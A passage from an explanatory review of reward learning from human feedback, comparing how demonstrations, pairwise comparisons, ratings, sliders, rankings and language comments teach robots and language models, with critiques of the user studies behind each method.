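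Language feedback has done well against comparisons. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* reports higher ratings for language on every survey item. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with paralysis, for whom effort matters more than for most users. Participants watched videos of an assistive robot helping to prepare a meal, then gave their preferences for its behavior by answering a questionnaire about settings such as speed, comparing pairs of settings, and commenting freely in speech or text. They rated the workload of commenting lower than that of comparing on all six NASA-TLX scales.

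The comparison method required an extreme number of answers, though. Participants had given about 41 of the 153 when the experimenters stopped each session after 30 minutes. Comments took just over six minutes, so much of the difference in workload may come from the length of the session. Active querying would reduce the number of comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues argue that it would still demand too much of these users. Comments also required less mental and physical effort than the questionnaire, even though they took two minutes longer.

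The same study shows that tiredness from giving one type of feedback can affect the ratings of another. One participant gave comments straight after the comparisons and was severely fatigued. That person's ratings alone raised the average effort and frustration for comments above the averages for the questionnaire.

Language is harder when people have to think of everything themselves. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 388 people taught a language model their views on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses are valid. Some wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted, while others labelled examples or answered the model's questions. People generally rated writing the paragraph as more mentally demanding, especially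 compared with labelling examples or answering yes-or-no questions. The participants with paralysis had an easier task because they were commenting on behaviour they had just watched.

### Ease and the quality of the data

People can give more feedback in the same time when it is easy to give, but their answers may be less consistent. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, measured effort and trained a system on the results. Ten annotators, mostly students of translation or interpreting, marked the wrong words in some machine translations and corrected others by rewriting them. Correcting a translation took about five times as long as marking one. All the annotators did the corrections first, so practice may account for part of the difference, but surely not most of it.

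The markings were less reliable than the corrections. Annotators' agreement with each other about how much of a sentence was wrong was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When annotators saw the same sentences again, they also agreed with themselves less on markings (0.52) than on corrections (0.82).

Yet the translation system improved about equally from markings and corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues trained it on roughly 1,000 sentences of each kind and scored its output by overlap with separate reference translations. The score rose from 23.9 to 24.6 with either type. With only a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort to collect as the markings, the score reached just 24.1. Markings, the easier type, were therefore the better use of annotators' time here, despite the inconsistency.

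When correcting, annotators often changed translations that were already adequate. They left only 0.3% of sentences untouched, compared with 26% when marking.

People's stated preferences differed from their choices. In the final survey, 60% said they generally preferred correcting, although marking was faster and so paid more per hour. When they could choose for each sentence, they chose marking 62% of the time.

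A simple calculation shows why speed is not enough. Suppose the robot is deciding between two equally likely reward functions, and each answer points to the true one with probability p. The information in one answer, measured in bits, is

information = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An answer that is always right gives 1 bit of information, and a random one gives none. An answer that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits, and one that is right 73% of the time, as our cup carrier's were when β was 1, gives 0.16. People would have to give the less reliable type of answer more than three times as fast to teach the robot as much per minute.

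Ratings of ease and confidence don't measure how often people's feedback is accurate, and people can misjudge even their own preferences. For example, one participant in Li and colleagues' experiment wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

Robotics researchers seldom measure both how mentally demanding feedback is to give and whether it is correct. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to robots. Five measured mental workload and two measured correctness, but only one measured both.

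## Do demonstrations or comparisons teach the reward better?

It is unclear from user studies whether demonstrations or comparisons teach the reward better. In one experiment with a real robot, people preferred the result of one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons to the result of five demonstrations, but nobody taught the robot with comparisons alone. Simulations suggest that demonstrations teach more than comparisons when people give feedback reliably, but less when they don't.

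### A demonstration first, then comparisons

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, argue that the two types make up for each other's weaknesses. A demonstration is evidence about every feature at once, but it is often inaccurate because robot arms are hard to control. A comparison is easier to get right, but the answer gives at most one bit of information. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to find roughly the right weights and comparisons to refine them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, added a better way of choosing comparisons and a rule for when to stop. The procedure then has six steps:

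1. The robot starts by treating all possible reward weights as equally likely.
2. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
3. Using the noisy-choice model, the robot raises the probability of weights that give the demonstrated path a high score.
4. The robot searches for the pair of trajectories that it expects to learn most from, and shows both to the person.
5. The person picks the better one, and the robot updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
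6. The robot repeats steps 4 and 5 until even the best remaining question would cost the person more than the answer is worth. The designer decides how to measure the cost, for example by the time an answer takes.

In the cup task, an error-free demonstration of the narrow detour showed that the ratio of the laptop weight to the speed weight was between 2/3 and 2. Comparing the narrow detour with either of the other paths would teach the robot nothing new, because the demonstration already implied that this detour was better than both. Comparing the wide detour with the straight path would raise the lower limit from 2/3 to 1.

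DemPref gives demonstrations less weight than comparisons. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and, in effect, to 1 for comparisons. They chose these values by hand, assuming that demonstrations are much noisier.

Step 4 is harder than it looks. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. If it shows two nearly identical paths, the person will pick either one half the time whichever reward is true, so the answer is worthless. A better question shows two paths, A and B, such that the person would pick A 90% of the time under one reward and B 90% of the time under the other. The robot can't predict the answer to either question. The original version of DemPref used a rule called volume removal, which looks for unpredictable answers and therefore rates both questions equally highly. Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with a rule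 that also considers whether the person will know the answer:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty about the answer

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the nearly identical paths and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the distinct ones.

Bıyık and colleagues had 15 participants compare behaviours in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 participants do so with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. With six answers per task, the method in *CRED* likewise recovered assigned rewards more consistently than the methods it was tested against. A study that tests demonstrations against badly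 chosen comparisons will therefore underrate comparisons.

### Testing the sequence on a real robot

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. The task was to get a robot's hand as close as possible to a goal without hitting a block, while keeping the arm low. Participants steered the arm with a keyboard. Everyone taught the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons, and the researchers varied which method came first. The robot then learned to maximise each reward in simulation and performed the task three times per reward, in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

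Participants judged that the robot taught with both types did the task better (p = 0.02) and said they would rather use that system to train a robot in future (p = 0.02). But they did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). With 15 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so one system may still have been noticeably easier.

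In their comments, participants explained why neither system felt easy. Several struggled with the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Others disliked waiting for the computer to generate the 15 comparisons, which took about 45 seconds each, or more than 11 minutes in total. One found the comparison questions tricky to understand and wanted to be told, for instance, which trajectory avoided collisions better.

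The robots taught only with demonstrations did worse than the researchers had expected, and many never reached for the goal. Palan and colleagues found that in several cases the robot had learned too high a weight for avoiding the block. This did little harm in the teaching layout, but in one test layout the block was closer to the robot, and the robot stayed away from it instead of reaching for the goal. Demonstrations in several layouts might have prevented the mistake.

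It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the comparisons themselves. The experiment tested five demonstrations against one demonstration plus 15 comparisons because a simulated teacher did about equally well with both. But an optimisation program computed the simulated demonstrations, whereas participants had to steer a seven-jointed arm from a keyboard, so the result partly reflects how difficult the keyboard was to use. The comparisons were also at a disadvantage, because this experiment still used volume removal.

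The experiment also cannot show whether the opening demonstration helped, because no group gave only comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues' later paper reports the same 15 people's results again, so it is not a replication.

### What the opening demonstration adds

Only simulations have tested DemPref against comparisons alone. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the simulated robot learned the reward as well as it did from about 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 in an arm-reaching task. One demonstration was thus worth between 10 and 25 comparisons. (Both papers say that each run had 25 comparisons, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation.)

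Starting with three demonstrations instead of one helped in the lander task and, early on, in the driving task, but it slowed learning in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations were harder to produce in the reaching task, so three poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. Three demonstrations were still better than none.

They also tried to make up for poor demonstrations. The robot shows the person the demonstrated trajectory alongside two new ones. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next round. With a poor demonstration in the driving task, the robot learned as much from ten of these rounds as it did from well over 25 without this feature. With a good demonstration, it learned as much from ten rounds as it otherwise did from about 20. These teachers were also simulated, and the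 experiment with 15 people did not include this feature.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot that will receive both demonstrations and comparisons should get the demonstrations first. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better comparison questions after seeing one. The proof holds for a single comparison. For a series, it requires the questions chosen after the demonstration to be at least as informative together as those the robot would have chosen without it. Picking the best question one at a time does not guarantee that.

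In simulations with 100 random rewards, the robot consistently learned slightly more when a perfect demonstration came before the 15 comparisons rather than after them. Leaving out the demonstration hurt learning much more than putting it last, especially when there were few comparisons.

With real people, the order might matter in other ways. The proof assumes that a person would give the same demonstration before or after the comparisons, but comparing the robot's attempts first may change what they show. It also assumes that the robot has no influence on the demonstration. If the robot can choose the starting position, a demonstration is itself a query, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the best order may then depend on how informative each query is and how much effort it takes. The proof also doesn't establish whether asking for a demonstration is a better use of the person's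 time than asking for more comparisons.

### When comparisons carry more information

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the source of the tile study described earlier, simulated a robot that could ask for a demonstration from any starting position or a comparison of any two trajectories, and calculated how much the robot should expect to learn from the best query of each type. Demonstrations taught more than comparisons when β was high and less when it was low.

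Comparisons taught the reward better even when β was the same for both types. The simulated people were equally reliable at both, so the advantage didn't come from answering comparisons more carefully. The result surprised the researchers because a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, so it should reveal more than a choice between two.

They explain it with a toy case in which most of the options say little about what the person wants. Here is a version with made-up numbers. A person cares about either the height of the robot's arm or its distance from a laptop, and wants that feature to be as large or as small as possible. This gives four equally likely rewards. The robot has 44 paths to choose from:

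- Four extreme paths take one feature to its highest or lowest value. Such a path earns 3 points if it does what the person wants and −3 if it does the opposite.
- Forty mild paths, ten in each direction for each feature, earn 1 point or −1.
- Any path that changes only the feature the person doesn't care about earns 0.5 points, whether it is extreme or mild.

A person giving a demonstration may choose any of the 44 paths. For a comparison, the robot picks the two paths whose comparison is most informative at that β. The expected information is then:

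| β | One demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 bits | 0.031 bits |
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 3 | 1.94 bits | 1.00 bit |

At β = 0.1, the person shows a mild path 91% of the time. Mild paths earn similar scores under all four rewards, so the robot learns almost nothing from seeing one. A comparison can leave out the mild paths. If the robot offers the highest and lowest paths, a person who cares about height chooses between 3 points and −3. They still choose wrongly about a third of the time, but the answer teaches the robot five times as much as a demonstration.

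At β = 3, the person demonstrates the right extreme path 96% of the time. The demonstration reveals both the feature they care about and the direction they want, which together amount to almost two bits. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit.

This complicates the advice to start with a demonstration. If the controls are so poor that people demonstrate almost at random, the robot may learn more by starting with comparisons. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues still holds in that case, since it assumes the robot will get both demonstrations and comparisons and concerns only their order.

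These figures are per query. Even at β = 3, the comparison teaches more per minute if the demonstration takes more than 1.94 times as long.

### Why it is worse to trust people too much

In the tile study's simulations, assuming too high a β led to much more regret than assuming too low a β.

The cup task shows why. As before, the robot starts out undecided between the true weights (3 for the laptop and 2 for speed) and weights of 0 and 2, and asks the person to compare the narrow detour with the straight path. This time the person slips and picks the straight path. The robot then asks again and gets the right answer. The table gives the probability that it assigns to the true weights:

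| Assumed β | After the wrong answer | After the right answer that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 27% |

Suppose the robot averages the two sets of weights in proportion to their probabilities and takes the path that scores highest. It will take the narrow detour whenever it gives the true weights a probability above 44%. A robot that assumes a β of 0.1 keeps to the detour throughout. With a β of 1, it goes over the laptop after the mistake but returns to the detour after the next answer, which is right. With a β of 5, it still carries the cup over the laptop after that answer.

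Assuming too low a β does less harm than assuming too high a β. If the person answers correctly the first time, the robot takes the detour whichever of the three values it assumes. More generally, the researchers prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their feedback whatever β the robot assumes. But the probability of a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

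They therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. In the simulations, robots that assumed too low a β behaved about as well as those that knew the true value. However, their estimates of the weights were less accurate, which could matter in a new environment.

Underestimating β can also make a robot ask for the wrong type of feedback. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1), but the robot assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback. It learned significantly better when it used the correct values to choose its queries.

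### Fitting β to real people

The tile study proposes a calibration phase in which people teach assigned rewards, so that the robot can find the value of β that makes their feedback most probable. For comparisons in which the better option always leads by the same amount, this takes one line:

β = ln(share right / share wrong) / reward gap

Someone who gets 18 out of 20 comparisons right when the gap is 1 has an estimated β of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 4.4. If all 20 answers are right, the formula gives an infinite β, the kind of overestimate the researchers warn about, and a designer would have to set an upper limit on β.

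Seven people aged 21 to 58 took part in the study. They taught five assigned rewards on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. For every reward, the researchers fitted each person's β to their feedback on the other four, then used that β to learn the remaining one. They compared the resulting regret with the regret when β was set to 1.

Fitting β reduced regret when the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). The reduction was even clearer when the robot used active querying to choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement from a more accurate β.

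These results show that a robot should allow for mistakes by people who are struggling, but they don't show that demonstrations are generally noisier than comparisons. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The agent moved six times a second and kept going in the same direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, people had as long as they liked, and the screen listed how many steps each trajectory had spent on each colour. They could calculate a trajectory's score by multiplying these numbers by the points for each colour and adding the results. The comparisons also came after all the demonstrations, so people had already practised the scoring.

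The p-values are also less convincing than they look. Seven people each taught five rewards, and the paper calculates its error bars from all 35 trials. If the significance tests did the same, they treated five results from one person as if they came from five different people, which makes p-values too small. The tests also compare a fitted β with an assumed one, rather than demonstrations with comparisons, so we can't tell from this study which type taught these people's rewards better.

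Each person also had to give 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons for calibration so that the robot could learn another reward from five of each. This could be worthwhile for someone who will teach a robot many tasks, if their β stays the same from task to task. But β depends on the controls and on how the task is displayed, so a β fitted to one kind of control may be wrong for another. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, 12 students demonstrated tasks with three kinds of control, and which kind they preferred depended on the purpose. They preferred guiding the arm by hand for controlling it, but remote control for collecting data on a large scale.

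People's comparisons aren't always close to perfect either. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of simulated robots. The screen displayed each clip's true score as a tiebreaker, yet for some kinds of pairs most volunteers chose the lower-scoring clip because the movement in the other looked clumsy or indirect. They were using a different standard from the one the researchers had programmed. Lowering β would make the robot give these answers less weight but would not teach it what the volunteers disliked.

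Fitting β has the same weakness with other systematic errors. In the tile study's simulations, it helped with a teacher who was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. Regret fell from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is perfect behaviour and 1 is random, compared with 0.05 for a robot given an exact model of the teacher's bias. But fitting did not help with a teacher who was too optimistic about what the agent's moves would lead to. At some levels of optimism, the wrong rewards explained the demonstrations about as well as the right one.

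### Does newer work support demonstrating first?

Merker and colleagues offer qualified support. They also start with demonstrations and then use comparisons, but their robot does not rely on everything it learned from the demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. Standard DemPref would treat that carelessness as a preference and have to use its early comparisons to correct the mistake.

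The method sorts the features into three groups before asking for comparisons. The robot keeps what it has learned about features that the demonstrations taught well, but for features that the person neglected, it discards what it has learned and starts again without favoring any weights. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have weights near zero. Because the robot is most uncertain about the neglected features, the information-gain rule selects comparisons about them.

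In simulation, this improved the reward the robot earned by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, relative to taking the demonstrations at face value. The researchers then tested it with 12 people, who answered ten comparisons for each of two versions of the coffee task, one where the earlier demonstrations had neglected the laptop and one where they had neglected the person. The robot earned significantly more reward after ten answers when it used the corrected starting point (p < 0.001). Telling people which feature to focus on also helped (p < 0.001), and one of Palan and colleagues' participants had asked for much the same help seven years earlier. The two changes together helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

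The experiment supports using comparisons to repair demonstrations, but the participants didn't give any demonstrations, so it can't show whether they would have taught the robot better by demonstrating again. The comparison with a demonstration group, described earlier, covered only workload.

The robot in this experiment also received the correct list of neglected features, which in practice it would have to infer from the demonstrations. When the simulated robot wrongly listed a well-taught feature, it discarded what the demonstrations had taught it about that feature. It then began with a worse reward and needed comparisons to relearn what it had lost.

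Telling people to focus on one feature can also backfire. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, performance improved over the first few comparisons and then declined. The robot learned about the neglected feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest asking the person to consider other features again once the robot has learned enough about that one, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

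## Do ratings or rankings teach more than a choice between two?

A rating or ranking can give a robot more information than a choice between two attempts, but people may not use a rating scale consistently. When 30 people taught a humanoid robot a ball game, those who chose between two attempts needed about half as many attempts before the first success as those who gave star ratings. In other experiments, ratings, sliders or comparisons of whole groups did better, mostly in how much feedback people gave or how well the learned reward predicted their answers. None of these experiments showed a statistically significant improvement in the robot's final behaviour.

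### How much one answer can carry

The most information that one answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers:

| Answer | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Trajectories to watch | Most bits per trajectory watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Slider with 21 positions between two trajectories | 21 | 4.4 | 2 | 2.2 |
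| Ranking of six | 720 | 9.5 | 6 | 1.6 |

People reach these limits only if they never make mistakes and every answer is equally likely beforehand. Still, if watching takes up most of the time, ratings start with a large advantage.

They can lose it because stars have no fixed meaning. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, list three problems: people use the same scale differently, what they see early on sets their standard (anchoring), and their standard moves over time (drift). Suppose in the cup task one person first sees the arm go straight over the laptop, takes this to be average, and gives it three stars. Another person with the same preferences first sees the narrow detour and gives that three stars. A robot with only these two ratings would conclude the paths are equally good, although both people would choose the detour if shown both.

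### Stars against choices on a real robot

Hindemith and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. Participants taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. An experimenter guided Pepper's arm through the movement once. The ball missed the cup, and every participant's robot started from that failed attempt.

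The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group gave each attempt one to five stars on the robot's tablet. The other group watched two attempts in a row and picked the better one. A session ended after five catches in a row or after 80 attempts. No participant knew how the learning algorithm worked, and the researchers deliberately didn't show them a successful movement.

| Measure | Stars | Choices | p-value |
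|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first catch | 36.0 | 18.9 | below 0.01 |
| Share of attempts that were catches | 18% | 30% | below 0.05 |
| Sessions with five catches in a row | 7 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not reported |
| Teaching time | 389 seconds | 432 seconds | 0.58 |
| How successful people thought the robot was (1–5) | 4.18 | 3.73 | 0.14 |
| Workload (1–5) | 1.91 | 2.06 | 0.70 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.57 | 0.54 |

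The robot failed to learn the game with just one person in each group, so the groups differed mainly in how quickly it learned. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as the one in sessions with five catches in a row would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Learning from choices took fewer attempts, but those sessions lasted slightly longer on average, perhaps partly because people who made choices replayed the movements more often.

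The researchers had expected people to enjoy making choices more than giving stars. They found no significant difference in workload, satisfaction, usability or impressions of the robot, and people who gave stars thought, on average, that their robot had done better. But with 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of just over one standard deviation or more.

The interviews contain direct evidence of drift. Several people gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but after the robot's first catch they gave five stars only for catches. The number of people who changed their standard this way is ten in the paper's text but six of 15 in a table. The reported chi-square statistic of 15.5 is closer to what ten would give (about 14) than to what six would give (about 7). In the other group, none of the 14 people counted said they had changed their strategy.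 Two people also gave generous ratings to motivate the robot.

This experiment compares feedback types, but it isn't strictly about learning a reward. Pepper's software described the movement with 50 numbers, and the feedback changed those numbers directly, without a separate reward model. The results show which feedback helped the robot find one good movement, but not whether the robot learned a rule that would also apply to a different cup or a longer string.

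### Was it the people or the algorithm?

The two groups' robots also learned by different algorithms. With stars, Pepper tried ten random variations of its current movement, waited for all ten ratings, and then adopted an average of the variations, weighted toward the highly rated ones. With choices, it tried a random change and its opposite, and the one the person picked became the new movement. In 80 attempts, Pepper could therefore update its movement eight times with stars and 40 times with choices. The researchers made the random changes shrink at the same rate per attempt in both groups, but that doesn't make up for the difference in updates.

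Rating in batches also keeps people from seeing the effect of each rating. One participant rated strictly to make the robot change its movement, but reported that it hadn't. Drift in a person's rating standard does the most harm within a batch, where a near miss that earned five stars early on counts as much as a later catch. A change in standard between batches does little harm, because the robot compares each rating only with others in the same batch.

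To find out whether the choice algorithm was simply better, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with two cameras that measured how far the ball was from the centre of the cup as it fell past the rim. The rating algorithm received the distance for each attempt, and the choice algorithm received whichever of the two attempts came closer. Each algorithm had 30 runs.

| | Taught by people | Taught by the cameras |
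|---|---|---|
| Attempts until first catch, rating algorithm | 36.0 | 24.1 |
| Attempts until first catch, choice algorithm | 18.9 | 27.9 |
| Share of catches, rating algorithm | 18% | 25% |
| Share of catches, choice algorithm | 30% | 19% |

With the cameras, the rating algorithm had a higher share of catches than the choice algorithm (p < 0.05), and the number of attempts until the first catch didn't differ significantly (p = 0.94). The choice algorithm was therefore not better in general. The researchers conclude that the two differed in the first experiment because people were much better at choosing than at rating.

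That conclusion is plausible but goes slightly too far. The cameras gave the rating algorithm exact distances, whereas people had only five stars. The follow-up therefore removed both human inconsistency and the coarse scale, and either change could explain why the rating algorithm improved. Rounding each camera measurement to one of five fixed levels would have separated the two explanations.

With the same algorithm, people's choices also led to a larger share of catches than the cameras' choices (30% against 19%). People can't have done better by judging distance more accurately, because the cameras measured it directly. A few participants said they had also considered the movement's momentum, which may predict a catch better than distance alone. The paper doesn't test the difference in catches, which may be partly due to chance.

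### More feedback in the same time

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), ratings did better than choices between two clips. Twenty people without expertise in the task taught simulated robots by judging video clips one to two seconds long. Seven taught a cheetah-like robot to run, seven taught a swimmer to move forward, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes choosing between two, in random order. The rating scale had two levels, so each rating could carry at most one bit of information, the same as a choice.

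People gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 choices, because a rating needs one clip and a choice needs two. They got through more clips when choosing, at 17.4 a minute. The gap was widest for the cheetah, where a choice took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. Participants also found choosing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

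The method has a sensible answer to differences between strict and lenient people. The robot predicts a total reward for each clip and rescales the predictions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then divides this range into bands, one for each rating, so that each band contains as many clips as the person gave that rating. If someone calls 80% of the clips bad, the "bad" band covers the lowest 80% of predictions. The probability that a clip with predicted score R gets rating i is

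P(rating i) ∝ exp(−k × (R − lower edge of band i) × (R − upper edge of band i))

The product is negative when R lies inside the band, so that band gets the highest probability. The constant k sets how reliable the ratings are assumed to be. A stricter rater has different band edges. Drift remains a problem because the same edges apply to early and late ratings.

The evidence that ratings produced better robots is weaker. White and colleagues report that ratings did at least as well as choices for the cheetah and the swimmer, but they give no significance tests. One person's ratings produced a cheetah that performed very poorly. The researchers then plotted results for only the top three participants, and in that plot ratings did better throughout. The plot is hard to interpret because they picked the best three of seven after seeing the results. For the backflip, they judged from videos that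 the best robot taught with ratings came closer to what they wanted.

We also don't know from these participants whether a finer scale would help. One author personally tested scales with two to eight levels on the cheetah, three times each, and found that three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. In simulations with computed ratings, more levels helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one.

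The order of the ratings influences learning indirectly in this method. The training rule uses only the probability of the rating the person gave, but the formula makes that probability smaller the further the predicted score is from the right band. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) is therefore only partly right when it criticises the method for treating the levels as unrelated categories whose order has no effect on the penalty for a wrong prediction.

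Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a different method to get more feedback per minute. Their display arranges all the clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The person selects two groups of clips and says which group is better. The software then pairs clips from one group with clips from the other and treats each pair as a separate choice. For groups of five and three clips, it makes five pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. Using all 15 possible pairs often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

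Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work tried this display and ordinary comparisons for 21 minutes each, and half began with each method. They taught the hopper to move right, with height as a tiebreaker. Because the researchers had assigned the goal, they could count mistakes.

| | Groups | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded | 86.7% more | |
| Preferences that were wrong | 10.8% | 12.8% |
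| Average true reward of the trained robot | 1043 | 648 |

Seven of the ten participants trained a better robot with groups. The researchers rightly don't claim statistical significance, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The 86.7% figure overstates how much more information people gave the robot, because one judgement about two groups counts as several preferences. Participants found the groups more efficient but harder to use. The participant who trained the best robot said ordinary comparisons were less mentally demanding.

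The paper's headline improvement of 69% comes from simulations. The simulated user knew the true reward of every clip and used it to pick groups that covered the whole range from bad to good, whereas real people have to find such groups by exploring. When Kompatscher and colleagues limited both methods to the same number of preferences, the advantage over ordinary comparisons was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

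### Saying how much better

Another option is to keep the two trajectories side by side and ask how much better one is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people answer with a slider running from −1 (strongly prefer one trajectory) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer the other). In their model, a person who makes no mistakes moves the slider in proportion to the difference in reward until it reaches either end.

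In the cup task, this can teach far more than a choice. Suppose the person puts the slider at 0.8 in favour of the wide detour over the straight path, and at 0.2 in favour of the narrow detour over the wide one. Let c be the reward difference that would move this person's slider all the way to the end. The answers give two equations:

0.8 × w_laptop − 0.8 × w_speed = 0.8 × c

−0.2 × w_laptop + 0.4 × w_speed = 0.2 × c

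Solving them gives the true ratio, with the laptop weight exactly 1.5 times the speed weight. Choices between every pair of paths could only show that the ratio is between 1 and 2. The unknown c cancels out, so a more cautious person who answered 0.4 and 0.1 would teach the same ratio. But if the person became more expressive after the first answer and put the second at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the robot would infer a ratio of 1.33, though in this case it would still take the right path.

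Wilde and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 18 and 14 people. Participants watched videos of a real Fetch robot (a mobile robot with one arm) serving a drink, and taught it which drink they wanted, how fast to move, and how to avoid a pan on the stove. They each compared ten pairs of videos using a slider and ten by choosing one video or answering "about equal". For both types of question, the robot picked pairs at random in the first experiment and informative pairs in the second.

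The reward learned from the slider predicted people's later answers better than the reward learned from choices in both experiments (p < 0.001). But people also gave those later answers on the slider, which may favour a robot trained on slider answers. People then watched the trajectory with the highest learned reward and rated how well it fitted their preferences. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the two methods, though the slider did slightly worse when the pairs were random and slightly better when they were informative. Participants found choices easier than the slider (p < 0.01) and, to the researchers' surprise, no less expressive.

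The slider may also be less precise than it appears. Based on pilot trials, the researchers assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.35. With errors that large, someone whose true answer is 0.2 would put the slider on the wrong side of the middle about a quarter of the time. Their main simulations, in which the slider clearly improved the robot's behaviour, assumed a standard deviation of only 0.1.

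### Rankings from people who disagree

Regardless of how many bits they carry, rankings have an advantage when several people teach a robot and it doesn't know who gave which answer. In that case, choices between two can hide that the people fall into different groups. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf is normally for cooked meals, the middle one is for fruit but already full, and the bottom one holds toys.

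Suppose that in one group, half the people rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another group, half rank them middle, top, bottom, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every choice between two shelves splits 50–50 in both groups, so no number of anonymous choices can tell the groups apart. A single complete ranking can, because everyone in the first group ranks the middle shelf second and everyone in the other group ranks the top shelf second.

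Earlier theoretical work, which Myers and colleagues extend, gives a number of items that is enough. With rankings of K trajectories, a robot can in principle distinguish up to

⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

groups, given unlimited answers. (The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial.) Two groups therefore call for rankings of six trajectories. This is a guarantee that six are enough, and fewer might do in some cases.

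Myers and colleagues tested their method with 24 people who ranked lunar lander flights and 26 who ranked videos of the banana task. In the lander experiment, people followed a random instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the robot had to learn that there were two goals. In the banana experiment, people worked in pairs, used their own preferences and took turns at random.

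Both experiments compared two ways of picking the six trajectories, active querying and random selection, and neither included a group that chose between two trajectories. Active querying led to faster learning (p < 0.05 in both). To reach the same final accuracy, it needed about 35% fewer rankings than random selection in the lander task and about 10% fewer in the banana task. The results show that a robot can learn two rewards at once from people's rankings. The experiments weren't designed to test whether rankings are worth the effort of watching six videos for each answer.

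### Ratings and choices of the same text

Language models often learn from people's judgements of written answers, and here too the form of the question can change which answer people seem to prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes an inconsistency between ratings and rankings of the same answers. To measure it, the researchers convert two separate ratings into a preference for the higher-rated answer, or a tie if the ratings are equal. They then check whether this matches the result when annotators compare the two answers directly.

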